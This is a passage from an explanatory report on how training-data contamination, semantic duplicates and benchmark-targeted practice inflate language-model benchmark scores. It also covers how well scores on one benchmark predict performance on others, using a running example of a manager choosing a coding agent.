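When Schaeffer and colleagues trained models for longer on new text, the memorised problems made up a smaller share of the training data, and the advantage from having seen them shrank. Bordt and colleagues had found the same decline in 2025 on multiple-choice tests, with models of up to 1.6 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems improved test loss for models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of the test, and worsened it for models that had seen more. The researchers think the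 heavily exposed models were learning some mathematics but forgetting the memorised solutions faster. A model's test score could therefore fall after fine-tuning because the model is forgetting leaked answers rather than losing ability.

The effect of these doses on a large commercial model is hard to predict. For a given number of copies, contamination lowered the loss of larger models more, but they also lost this advantage more readily when trained on new text. The largest model in the study had 344 million parameters, while Kimi K3.1 Pro has around 3 trillion. The small models could also solve hardly any MATH problems that they hadn't seen in training, so the study can't show how memorization and real ability combine in a model that has both.

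*LEAKSCALE* (Singh, 2026) used larger models and tasks that nobody could solve without inside information. In one example, a program has to select records above a cut-off of 3, 5, 7 or 9. The right cut-off depends on a code in the task, and only a private list connects codes to cut-offs. Singh trained two versions of each model, each on a different half of the list, repeating every entry 32 times. Both versions then attempted all the tasks, so the version that hadn't seen an entry served as the comparison for the one that had.

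| Model and type of task | Not exposed | Exposed | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, database queries | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B, database queries | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 |

All four gains are larger than chance would explain, but they are only 4 to 14% of the roughly 75 points that perfect memory would have added. The larger model gained more on database queries and less on Python, so the gains did not consistently rise or fall with model size. Singh tested only one dose and trained only one version for each half of the list, so another training run might give different gains.

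Rewording the tasks barely changed the gains, which averaged 6.3 points, but they fell to about 4 points when Singh also renamed the fields in the data. On MATH, rewording removed the whole advantage. The results probably differ because of what the models had to remember. A reworded LeakScale task still contains the same code, which is all the model needs to recall the answer. On MATH, the small models had memorised long passages, and reworded problems no longer prompted the models to recall them. Rewording a benchmark is therefore a poor check for leaks when the useful information is a short fact, such as which file in SymPy contains the bug.

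### Forecasters tested on events that have already happened

Researchers testing forecasting systems often ask a language model to "predict" events whose outcomes are already known, because waiting to see whether predictions come true can take months or years. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka and colleagues (2025) argue that information from after the forecast date can leak to the model in many ways, which makes the results hard to trust.

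The answer to a test case may be in the training data. Filtering out matches to the test case won't remove an outcome such as an election result, because thousands of articles report it in different words and later writers take it for granted. Researchers therefore usually choose events from after the model's training cutoff, the date at which its data supposedly end. But a stated cutoff may apply only to pretraining, and post-training can add newer text.

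A few leaked outcomes can change how a model ranks against human forecasters. Researchers often grade forecasts by the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a model would score 0.20 without leaks and human forecasters score 0.17. If the model already knows the outcome of one question in five and scores 0 on those, its average drops to 0.16, and it appears to beat the humans.

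Web search can also leak answers. A forecasting system tested on past events should see only what was available on the forecast date. Restricting results by publication date does not ensure this, because publishers update old pages. The choice of results can also reveal the outcome. For example, a search engine today may rank an obscure 2023 article about a small bank near the top because the bank later collapsed.

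Even the list of questions can leak the answers. Suppose someone wrote 100 questions in 2024 asking whether particular companies would go bankrupt by the end of 2030. A researcher in 2026 can grade only the questions about companies that have already gone bankrupt, because the others still have time to. A system that predicts bankruptcy every time therefore gets a perfect score. The researcher can avoid this by using only questions whose deadline has passed.

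The cleanest test is to record forecasts before the events happen, so the outcomes can't be in the training data. This is slow, and developers may have replaced the model by the time enough outcomes are known. Researchers can shorten the wait by asking about the next few weeks, but accuracy on those questions may not carry over to forecasts about the next few years.

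## Training on close equivalents of a test

A developer could keep all 500 of the manager's bugs, and every copy of them, out of an agent's training data. The agent could still have trained on other SymPy crashes with the same cause, or on thousands of bugs that the developer wrote to resemble the benchmark's. Its score would then depend partly on how closely the bugs it trained on matched those in the test, and might overstate how well it repairs bugs in general.

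Psychologists who test animals face the same problem. As *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) explains, they have to consider an animal's previous training and how familiar it is with the test setup, because it may have learned to solve the task without the ability they want to measure.

### The same problem in other words

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) studies semantic duplicates, which are training examples that are worded differently from a test item but teach a model enough to solve it. For instance, one exercise in MBPP, a set of short Python problems, is to write a function that flattens a nested list, turning [1, [2, [3]]] into [1, 2, 3]. The researchers found such a function in the published training data of Olmo 3, a language model. Its name, description and method differ from the test item's, so a filter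 that looks for shared text would miss it.

Olmo 3's pretraining data were too large to search in full, so the researchers searched a random 1% of them, plus all the main post-training data. They converted each piece of text into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. For each test problem, they took up to 100 of the closest matches from each of five datasets and had a language model judge whether they were duplicates. A stronger model then rechecked the pairs that the first model had flagged.

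They found at least one duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming-contest site. They call these figures lower bounds, because they searched only part of the data and the judge missed some duplicates.

False alarms, by contrast, inflate the figures. In a hand-labelled sample, the judge wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of non-duplicate pairs, and a problem counts as having a duplicate if even one of its matches is flagged. With 500 matches per problem, a false-alarm rate of just 0.3% after rechecking would by itself produce a figure of about 78%. The MBPP result is safer because about 40% of the matches sampled from the closest 0.1% of the data were duplicates, far more than false alarms could explain. For CodeForces, the single closest match was a duplicate for 28.4% of problems, also well above the judge's error rate.

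The researchers then tested several AI developers' filters on the duplicates they had found. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of them. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones. The Olmo team had already filtered the data, possibly removing the copies that were easiest to find, so this test may slightly understate how well the filters work. But it shows that a developer can filter in good faith and still train on equivalents of most of a test.

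When a training set is small, developers can screen it for tasks that match test cases in meaning. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* had 1,535 training tasks to compare with 3,251 test cases, or about 5 million possible pairs. Comparing a whole pretraining corpus this way would take far more work.

### Training on half of a benchmark

To measure how duplicates affect scores, Spiesberger and colleagues randomly split each of three benchmarks in half. They trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 on one half (the "seen" half), using either exact copies or semantic duplicates of its items, then tested it on the original items from both halves. They also tested the model on a related benchmark each time, as a control.

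The first benchmark was a set of 250 murder mysteries from MuSR. A program generates each mystery from a tree of facts that determines the answer, so the researchers could make a duplicate by keeping the tree and generating a new story. The second benchmark was ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, and the third was MBPP. The controls were True Detective (detective puzzles), ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and HumanEval (short programming problems).

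| Benchmark and training data | Score before | Seen half after | Unseen half after | Control before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 28.3%, 27.7% |
| MuSR, same facts in a new story | 66.0% | 85.8% | 86.2% | 28.3%, 29.3% |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 50.1%, 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% | 50.1%, 49.3% |
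| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.3%, 49.2% |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3%, 67.0% |

On MuSR, scores rose by 20 to 22 points on both the seen and unseen halves. Memorising answers would have raised scores only on the seen half, so the model must have learned something the mysteries have in common. Yet it did not improve on True Detective. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization, meaning the gain extends to other items in the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks.

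It is less clear what the model learned. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked solutions the model trained on, and the researchers found that a better teacher produced larger gains. Part of the improvement may have come from learning how to reason through a mystery, which is closer to a skill than a trick. The researchers also trained Olmo 3 on the texts in its own data that were closest to MuSR without being duplicates. This barely changed its score, and they conclude that a similar topic isn't enough to improve it. But those texts were not very close to MuSR, and nothing the researchers found in the data resembled a MuSR mystery, so the result doesn't show how practice on other kinds of mystery would affect the score.

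On MBPP, by contrast, exact copies helped mainly on the seen half, while semantic duplicates helped about equally on both halves. The semantic duplicates also raised the HumanEval score by almost 12 points, more than they raised the score on either half of MBPP, which is the opposite of what shallow generalization would produce.

The ZebraLogic results are the hardest to interpret because at least 49.5% of the puzzles, including many treated as unseen, were already in Olmo 3's training data word for word. The Olmo team has since fixed this. Training on paraphrases barely raised scores, and training on duplicates that combined three kinds of alteration lowered them by more than 8 points on both halves.

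Two of the controls were weak. Olmo 3 scored 28% on True Detective, where random guessing would get about 24%. When a test is that hard for a model, a real but modest improvement in reasoning may not change the score. The other weak control, ARC-Challenge, doesn't test logic puzzles. HumanEval was the only control that was both similar to its benchmark and well above chance, and the gain did carry over to it. The case for shallow generalization in these experiments therefore rests mainly on MuSR. Spiesberger and colleagues accept that a control whose score doesn't change is only weak evidence, and recommend that evaluators report a control that comes from the same field and on which the model scores well above chance.

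### A more realistic dose

Ordinary training would include far fewer duplicates among far more text. The researchers estimated the natural rate from MBPP, where about 40% of the closest 0.1% of matches were duplicates. This means that about 4 in 10,000 examples in the data are duplicates of each MBPP problem (0.4 × 0.001).

They then trained three models on 10,000 ordinary examples each. In a second run, they replaced 500 of these with four semantic duplicates of each of the 125 mysteries in one half of MuSR. After ten passes through the data, these were the differences between the two runs:

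| Model | Gain on seen half | Gain on unseen half |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 points | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.2 points | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.3 points | 11.4 points |

Part of Olmo 3's gain from duplicates comes from a decline in the run without them. After five passes, the two runs did equally well on the unseen half. The run without duplicates then fell from 57.4% to 51.0%, while the run with them finished at about 62.4%. The two Qwen models are better evidence because their scores without duplicates ended higher than they started. However, Qwen3 also improved modestly on True Detective when trained on duplicates, so its gain may not have been entirely shallow.

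The rate of duplicates in the experiment is realistic only in a limited sense. The researchers found no duplicates of MuSR in the data they searched, so they used the rate for MBPP, a benchmark of beginners' exercises that programmers often solve and discuss. If that rate applied to each of the 257 problems in the version of MBPP's test set they used, about 10% of Olmo 3's data would be MBPP duplicates, unless many examples duplicate several problems. The models were also small, and duplicates might affect a commercial model differently. However, many developers now generate reworded training data, so their corpora could contain more duplicates than Olmo 3's.

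### What the score on the unseen half means

The unseen half of MuSR would pass the usual checks on a held-out test. Its mysteries were not in the training data, nobody chose the model by its score on them, and the split was random, so they were of the same kind as the others. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies, and it gives a margin of 12 points for 125 mysteries. A score of 87% is then good evidence that the model solves at least 75% of mysteries that the same program could generate.

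That conclusion is sound, but it covers a narrower population than the benchmark's name, "multistep soft reasoning" (MuSR), suggests. The score on the other detective puzzles did not change, so the rise from 66% to 87% is not evidence of progress in reasoning generally, though someone could easily take it that way.

A gain that spreads to unseen items also makes leaks harder to measure, because it raises scores on both leaked and unseen items, and the difference between them understates the leak's effect. In the last section, ERNIE's scores on leaked and other GSM8K problems differed by only about 6 points, which suggested that the leak had added little. If training on the leaked problems also taught ERNIE how to solve the others, the leak added more than that difference suggests. On MuSR, training added about 20 points, but the difference between scores on trained and unseen items would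 have been less than a point.

For the manager, the equivalent would be an agent that had trained on thousands of other bugs from the benchmark's 12 projects. It might learn where SymPy keeps its parsing code and how its maintainers prefer to fix bugs. It would then do well on SymPy bugs it had never seen, but its knowledge of SymPy would not help at her company.

### Familiar tasks with changed requirements

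Developers can also deliberately try to raise a benchmark score without using the test cases themselves. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls this benchmark-targeted training and distinguishes it from leaks. Developers might generate examples similar to the test cases, train the model to give answers in the expected format, or guess what the grader rewards. Evaluators can look for this by changing the tasks slightly and seeing whether the score drops.

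Gavin Lo and Justin Lo did this in October 2026 with MaxxBench. They took 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark for coding agents, and changed either the requirements or the agent's starting code. One change, for example, required lowercase filenames. They updated the solutions and tests to match. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's task writers made up the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects involved, so an agent is less likely to have learned them from GitHub.

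Lo and Lo found that many agents did much worse on the changed tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports an independent replication with two models:

| Model | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |

The paper presents this as a sign that the models may have overfitted to the benchmark. But the changed tasks could simply be harder, since an extra requirement can cause even an agent that has never seen the original task to fail. DeepSeek passed the changed tasks 82% as often as the original ones, and Kimi 81% as often. If any competent agent misses the added requirement a little under a fifth of the time, both models would have dropped by about this much without any special practice on DeepSWE. The two drops are similar, which fits this explanation, but they would also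 be similar if both developers had trained toward the benchmark to the same extent.

Giving both versions to people or agents that had seen neither could settle the question. If they also scored about 15 points lower on the changed version, that version would be harder, and if they did equally well on both, familiarity would be the better explanation. Looking at how agents fail would also help. An agent that reads an instruction to use lowercase filenames but uses the original task's filenames may be following a habit it learned from the benchmark, though it might have learned the same habit from ordinary code.

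The manager's company will have its own rules about filenames and much else. Whether such rules make tasks harder or just unfamiliar, 83.8% on the original tasks is too optimistic an estimate for work that includes them.

### The case for practice

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that models, like people, can legitimately practise for a test. They use "training on the test task" for any training method that uses knowledge of the evaluation, such as adding question-and-answer data to pretraining or choosing training data by how much they raise benchmark scores. They say that, unlike training on the test cases, this "is not a malpractice" and is probably unavoidable.

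Lack of practice can also make a score too low. A base model is trained to continue text, so it may have learned a fact but be unable to pick the right letter from four options. Some of the older models in their study did no better than random guessing because they were unfamiliar with the test, and they gained more than 10 points after practice.

However, practice makes it hard to compare models that have had different amounts of it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues took 56 base models and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report such practices. They fitted this equation:

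A = α max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r + ε,

where A is accuracy, C is the amount of computing used in pretraining, cₑ is the point at which a model starts to beat random guessing, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, α measures how fast accuracy grows with computing, and ε is random noise. θ is therefore the newer models' average advantage over older ones that used the same amount of computing. It was 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K, the school arithmetic test.

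They then gave every model the same extra training before each test. For MMLU, this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematical examples. The newer models' advantage shrank to half a point on each test, which chance could explain. Models trained with more computing power still scored higher, so the extra training hadn't just brought every model to the same level.

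The researchers also reproduced the advantage among older models by training only some of them on close equivalents of the tests. Those models led the rest by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. When the researchers then trained both groups on the same data, the lead fell to 0.6 points on each test.

Another experiment suggests that the newer models led because they were better at multiple choice, rather than because test questions had leaked. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag (a test of common sense) normally show a model only the question, and the evaluator checks which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation. The newer models had no clear advantage in this format, but they were well ahead when the researchers listed the four options with the same questions, as in MMLU. If they had memorised the questions, they should have led in both formats.

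The study covers models from 2022 to 2024, so it doesn't show how much of the progress since then comes from practice. It also doesn't show that practice is worthless, since someone who wants a model to solve school arithmetic problems has good reason to prefer one that has practised them. The 19-point lead on GSM8K was a real difference in what the models could do at the time, even if an older model could have caught up with the same training.

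### Which comparison answers which question

The two studies are compatible because they address different inferences. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues defend practice as a way to improve at a task, and their adjusted scores show how models compare after equal practice. Spiesberger and colleagues object to treating a practised score as evidence of a broad ability. A high score after practice supports a prediction that the model will do well on similar tasks. Predicting its performance on different tasks also requires testing it on some of them.

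Spiesberger and colleagues consider a more radical defence of this practice: a developer could train a model on every common task, so that users rarely ask for anything unfamiliar. Shallow generalization might then do little harm. They accept this as a valid aim but say evaluators should then state openly that they have departed from the assumptions behind held-out tests. They also doubt that even perfect performance on familiar kinds of task would mean a model could handle new ones. The defence is most convincing for work that many people do in much the same way, and less so for a company whose software is unlike anyone else's.

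Suppose the manager is choosing between two agents that scored 80% and 70% on the benchmark. If she plans to use one without further training, she should test both as they are on her company's old bugs, and it doesn't matter whether the better one improved through practice. If she plans to train the agent on the company's archive first, the 10-point lead could disappear, as the newer models' lead did, so she should train both on the same part of the archive and compare them on the rest.

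How the manager divides the archive into training and test sets affects what she can conclude. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents learn from experience of business tasks, warns that if the training tasks demonstrate the exact procedure the test requires, an improvement may only show that the agent can reuse a template. If the two sets have nothing in common, an agent that can learn may still fail to improve, because it had nothing relevant to learn from. *GDPevo* therefore spreads business rules across five training tasks and combines them in new ways in five test tasks. The manager could do something similar by training both agents on bugs that each involve one part of the company's software, such as billing or user accounts, and testing them on bugs that involve two parts at once.

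## How well benchmark scores predict performance on other tasks

Dozens of agents already have public scores on mathematics, science and coding benchmarks. Testing them all on the company's old bugs would be expensive, so the manager might hope to predict from the public scores how each would do. A held-out test doesn't justify this prediction, because it covers only more cases of the kind tested. She also has to assume that agents that do better on the benchmarks do better on her bugs. If she wants a success rate for each agent rather than just a ranking, she has to assume that the gaps between their benchmark scores predict the gaps between their success rates on her bugs.

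Freiesleben and Zezulka call it extrapolation to infer performance on one benchmark from scores on another, and conceptualization to infer performance on a task in the everyday sense of the word. Researchers can check an extrapolation by running the same systems on both benchmarks.

### What carries over from ImageNet

Freiesleben and Zezulka examine both steps for ImageNet. The lowest error reported in its yearly contest fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, and researchers took this as progress in image classification generally.

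There is good evidence that models' rankings on a benchmark carry over to other tasks, but poor evidence that their scores do. In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues took 16 models trained on ImageNet, tested them on other image-classification tasks, and found that they ranked in almost the same order as on ImageNet. Salaudeen and Hardt later built an alternative dataset, ImageNot, and trained six well-known model architectures on it. The advances that had raised accuracy on ImageNet raised it by similar amounts on ImageNot. But a model's accuracy often drops sharply on new images, or even on slightly altered copies of old ones.

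The contest's definition of a correct answer is harder to defend. It counted an answer as correct if the right label was among a program's five guesses. A program shown a miniature schnauzer could therefore guess "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" and be marked correct. A program that guessed two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign would be marked wrong, even though those are all reasonable guesses for a picture of a dog in a street. About a fifth of the images have more than one plausible label. When experts listed every label that fitted, the newer programs' gains over older ones shrank.

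Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores are stronger evidence of how programs rank at classifying images than of how often each will be wrong. With evidence like that, the manager could choose between two agents but couldn't tell whether either was good enough.

Even the ranking of methods can change on new data. Piérard and colleagues tried to predict how computer-vision methods would rank on new kinds of images and found this "far from being an easy or solved problem" (cited in Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026, *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*).

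### Filling in a table of scores

If models that do well on some benchmarks tend to do well on others, a few scores should predict the rest. In 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto developed this idea in *Observational Scaling Laws*. They reduced each model's scores on standard benchmarks to a few numbers, then used those numbers to predict its performance on other tasks, including agent tasks.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) introduces BenchPress, a program that predicts a model's missing benchmark scores from whatever scores that model has, without needing the same standard benchmarks for every model. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Only 2,604 of the 11,172 possible scores (23.3%) were available, and BenchPress fills in the rest.

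It first converts percentages to odds, because adding percentage points can give impossible scores. Suppose a typical model scores 50% on one benchmark and 90% on an easier one, and a new model scores 80% on the first. Adding the same 30 points to the second would give 120%. In odds, the new model's 4:1 on the first benchmark is four times the typical model's 1:1. Multiplying the typical model's 9:1 on the easier benchmark by four gives 36:1, or a predicted score of 97%.

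BenchPress takes the logarithms of the odds and rescales each benchmark so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. It then fits this formula to the known scores:

predicted value = overall average + model's level + benchmark's level + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂.

The model's level is how far its known scores are above or below the overall average, and the benchmark's level is the same for a column. The last two terms allow for models with different strengths. Each model has its own u₁ and u₂, and each benchmark has its own v₁ and v₂. For example, suppose v₁ is 0.5 for a coding benchmark and −0.5 for a mathematics one. A model with a u₁ of 0.6 should then score 0.3 standard deviations higher on the coding benchmark than its general level suggests, and 0.3 lower on the mathematics one. The program chooses the values that best reproduce the known scores, with a penalty for large values to limit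 overfitting. It can then calculate a value for every empty cell and convert it back to a percentage.

These underlying numbers are called factors. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose two because a similar method predicted hidden scores best with two. They also found that two factors account for over 90% of the variation in parts of the table with no empty cells. This is weaker evidence because some of those parts are tiny. One has only 6 models, and it takes few factors to summarise 6 rows.

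### How accurate the predictions are

Zeng and Papailiopoulos took a table of benchmark scores, hid about half of each model's scores, and predicted them from the rest. The median error was 4.6 percentage points, but some predictions were off by much more. The hidden scores were not very precise either, because the table mixes scores from AI companies with scores from independent testers, who may have used different instructions and settings.

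A developer might want to run a few well-chosen benchmarks and predict scores on the rest. The best five the researchers found were GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), Humanity's Last Exam, the contest site Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1, which gave a median error of 3.93 points. The error is this low partly because the researchers chose the five by how well they predicted this same table of scores, and counted the scores on those five as predictions with no error. They warn that the result doesn't show how well the same five would work elsewhere.

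The researchers also asked GPT-5.5 to predict the hidden scores from the scores of five similar models. Its median error was 4.70 points when they concealed the names of the models and benchmarks, and 3.50 points when they revealed them. The names may have helped it reason about the models, but it may also have remembered some published scores, which would be the same problem that arises when testing a forecaster on past events.

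BenchPress is less accurate on benchmarks where models' scores vary widely or that few models have been tested on, and for models that score low or don't reason at length before answering. Above all, its accuracy depends on having benchmarks whose scores are closely correlated with the target's. Errors rose when the researchers removed the most closely correlated benchmarks, but removing all the benchmarks on the same subject as the target made no detectable difference. Someone predicting a coding score should therefore look for benchmarks on which the same models do well, whether or not they involve coding.

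The researchers trained a second program to estimate how far each prediction could be trusted. The median error was 1.83 points among the fifth of predictions that it rated most reliable. A developer could accept those predictions and run the benchmarks for the rest.

### Ranks, averages and single results

A median error of 4.6 points matters less for some decisions than for others. If one agent would score 80% on a benchmark and another 60%, predictions that are 5 points off will still put them in the right order. Zeng and Papailiopoulos compared pairs of models on the same benchmark, with at least one of the two scores predicted:

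| Pairs included | Correct order |
|---|---|
| All pairs without ties | 83.8% |
| At least 2 points apart | 88.0% |
| At least 5 points apart | 92.1% |

The predictions are much less useful for close competitors, which are often the models buyers are choosing between. The table implies that for models less than 5 points apart, the predicted order was right only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. This estimate is rough because the table's percentages are medians across benchmarks rather than averages over all pairs.

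An average over many benchmarks is easier to predict than a single benchmark score, provided the prediction errors are unrelated. If predictions for 16 coding benchmarks each have a typical error of 7 points, their average will have a typical error of 7/√16, or 1.75 points. But if an agent is worse at coding than its other scores suggest, the predictions will all be too high, and averaging them won't remove that error.

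BenchPress uses only total scores, which don't show how an agent will handle a particular bug. Two agents that both score 80% on a benchmark have the same entry for that benchmark, even if only one of them repairs the bug that is stopping the company's customers from logging in. Zeng and Papailiopoulos suggest extending the method to individual test items, which would require each model's result on every item.

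### Scores that rise together over time

Benchmark scores can be correlated just because newer models do better on everything. Suppose models improve at coding and law every year, for unrelated reasons. Over four successive years, the average score on both a coding benchmark and a law benchmark is 20%, 35%, 50% and 65%. Within each year, scores on each benchmark have a standard deviation of 5 points, and models that are better at coding are no better at law. The correlation across all four years is still about 0.92, but coding scores wouldn't help someone predict which of two models from the same year is better at law.

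Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, measured how much this matters on a leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, an independent company that puts every model through the same procedure. On 6 July 2026, the leaderboard had enough scores across twelve benchmarks for 421 configurations, each a model with a particular setting. The main results come from the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve.

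One factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks had in common. Release date explained about half the variation in configurations' values on that factor (R² = 0.505). When Zhu adjusted every benchmark for release date, the first factor's share fell to 59.6%. The size of this fall is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33.

Zhu also predicted scores on four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or long tasks with tools, which the paper calls economic benchmarks. Release timing and model scale alone accounted for 46% of the variation in these scores, while the average of a model's other benchmark scores accounted for 77%. Much of that 77% may reflect the shared trend with timing and scale rather than scores carrying over from one kind of task to another. If we set aside the 46%, the average accounts for at least 31 of the remaining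 54 points, or roughly 58%. A buyer comparing models of similar age and size should therefore expect the average to account for closer to 58% of the variation than 77%.

Newer models are better partly because developers have found better methods and data, and someone forecasting next year's models has good reason to use this trend. The trend is misleading mainly when people want to compare models from the same period. For instance, the pairs in the BenchPress table can include GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5.5, which were released more than two years apart and which anyone could rank without looking at a benchmark.

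### One general index or several factors

Even if one factor dominates, a single index of ability may not contain everything useful. Studies disagree about how many factors there are. Zhu notes that one study found three among 29 models and another found eight among 60, and that the count depends partly on the rule for keeping a factor. Zhu decided before the analysis to keep a factor only if it accounted for more variation than chance would produce in random data of the same size. Only one factor passed, so by this test the economic benchmarks don't measure a separate ability.

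A second test gave a different result. Zhu predicted each economic benchmark from the other eleven, using either their average or three factors calculated from them. The three factors predicted better, with a mean squared error 0.037 lower (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055) on a scale where each benchmark has a standard deviation of 1. On a benchmark where models' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, that would reduce the typical error from about 7.1 points to 6.5. The improvement is probably real but too small for most buyers to notice.

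Zhu got this result with linear methods, which predict a score from a weighted sum of the factors. The average did better with tree-based methods, which sort models into groups by a series of cut-offs. Zhu gives more weight to the linear results because those methods predicted the economic scores more accurately. Still, the plan did not specify a method, and the factors' advantage is less convincing because it depends on that choice.

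The three factors also predicted seven of the eight other benchmarks better than the average did. This suggests that one index leaves out some useful information, but not that economic benchmarks are special. Each economic benchmark's prediction could also draw on the other three economic benchmarks. To find out whether academic tests predict professional work, Zhu would have had to withhold all four at once.

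### Commonsense benchmarks and outside tasks

Benchmarks that predict one another may not predict performance on other tasks. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) compared models' scores on four well-known common-sense benchmarks (WinoGrande, HellaSwag, Social IQA and Physical IQA) with their performance on eight other tasks that should require common sense. These tasks included recognising sarcasm, understanding indirect requests, and working out what a character in a story wrongly believes. The study used 23 openly available models from six families, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters.

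The study used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two tests rank the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. WinoGrande scores had a correlation of 0.88 with scores on the false-belief task. The commonsense benchmarks also predicted performance on TRIP, which tests whether a model can follow physical changes in a story, and to some extent on a test of sarcasm. They predicted little about performance on most of the other tasks. On a task about what speakers imply without saying, several correlations were negative, so models that scored better on those benchmarks tended to do worse.

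Across all comparisons, a model's rank changed by an average of six places between a commonsense benchmark and an outside task. Randomly shuffling 23 models would move each by about 7.7 places on average. The top three on the benchmark and the top three on the outside task usually shared only about one model.

Some of the weak results may be due to noise. One of the outside tasks has only 31 items, so the score of a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of 9 points, which is enough to change the ranking of models with similar scores. But noise can't easily explain why TRIP, with about 100 items, was predictable while other tasks with more items weren't.

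The researchers tried a revised version of each of the four benchmarks, in which others had removed or reworded faulty items, but this didn't improve prediction either. Three of the revised versions gave much the same ranking as the originals. The fourth, a reworded WinoGrande, gave a different ranking, and its correlation with the false-belief task was only 0.35.

The commonsense benchmarks might predict outside tasks only because they measure general ability. To check this, Gevers and Daelemans also tested the models on grammar, science and mathematics. After they controlled for these scores, model size and model family, no correlation between a commonsense benchmark and an outside task remained statistically significant. But with only 23 models, they could easily have missed a real effect.

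They then tested prediction on unfamiliar models by fitting a formula to five families and applying it to the sixth. These are the R² values for accuracy on the two tasks that improved most. A value of 0 means the formula did no better than predicting the average for every model, and a negative value means it did worse.

| Outside task | Size and general tests | With commonsense scores added |
|---|---|---|
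| False beliefs | −0.28 | 0.48 |
| TRIP | 0.04 | 0.45 |

Here the commonsense scores clearly improved the predictions, but may not have done so by measuring common sense. Graduate-level science questions and college mathematics were probably too hard to distinguish the weaker models. If so, the general tests measured general ability poorly, and HellaSwag and the other commonsense benchmarks could have improved the predictions by measuring it better. In support of this explanation, benchmarks of social reasoning were not consistently better at predicting social tasks, nor benchmarks of physical reasoning at predicting physical ones. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found something similar when they removed benchmarks on the same subject.

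The models in this study are small or old by current standards, and the researchers scored them by which answer each model gave the highest probability, not by the text it generated. The correlations could differ for the agents the manager is considering. But someone who chose among these 23 models by their commonsense scores would often have picked the wrong one for the job.

### New models and new tasks

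The models and benchmarks in a table of scores form something like a validation domain, and the manager's agent may be newer than any model in the table. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested this case with 27 models released between early 2025 and November 2025. For each one, they fitted BenchPress only to the scores of models released earlier, revealed a few of the new model's scores at random, and predicted the rest.

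They again counted each revealed score as a prediction with no error, so the median error would fall as they revealed more scores, even if the predictions got no better. The last column of this table shows an estimate of that effect for a model with 30 scores, assuming the errors follow a bell curve.

| Scores revealed | Median error reported | Median error if predictions had not improved |
|---|---|---|
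| 1 | 9.20 points | 9.20 points |
| 5 | 4.83 points | about 7.5 points |
| 10 | 2.57 points | about 4.6 points |

The predictions improved, but by less than the reported figures suggest. With 10 of 30 scores revealed, about three quarters of the predictions for the other 20 would be off by more than 2.57 points.

BenchPress also predicts less accurately from tables of older models. In another experiment, the researchers predicted the newest third of their models from either the oldest third or the middle third, and the middle third gave better results. The table therefore needs regular updates with recent models. Even then, the researchers say BenchPress can't reliably predict the scores of a model whose pattern of strengths is unlike any in the table. Training an agent heavily on one benchmark's kind of task could produce such a pattern, because the MuSR experiments showed that this training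 may not raise its scores on related benchmarks.

Performance on a new task is harder to predict than the performance of a new model. BenchPress can predict a new model's other scores once it has a few of them, but it can't predict scores on a benchmark that no model has taken, because it has no data from which to estimate the benchmark's level or its v₁ and v₂. Zhu left each withheld benchmark out when calculating the factors, but then used other models' scores on it to learn how the factors related to it, so these benchmarks were not new in this sense either.

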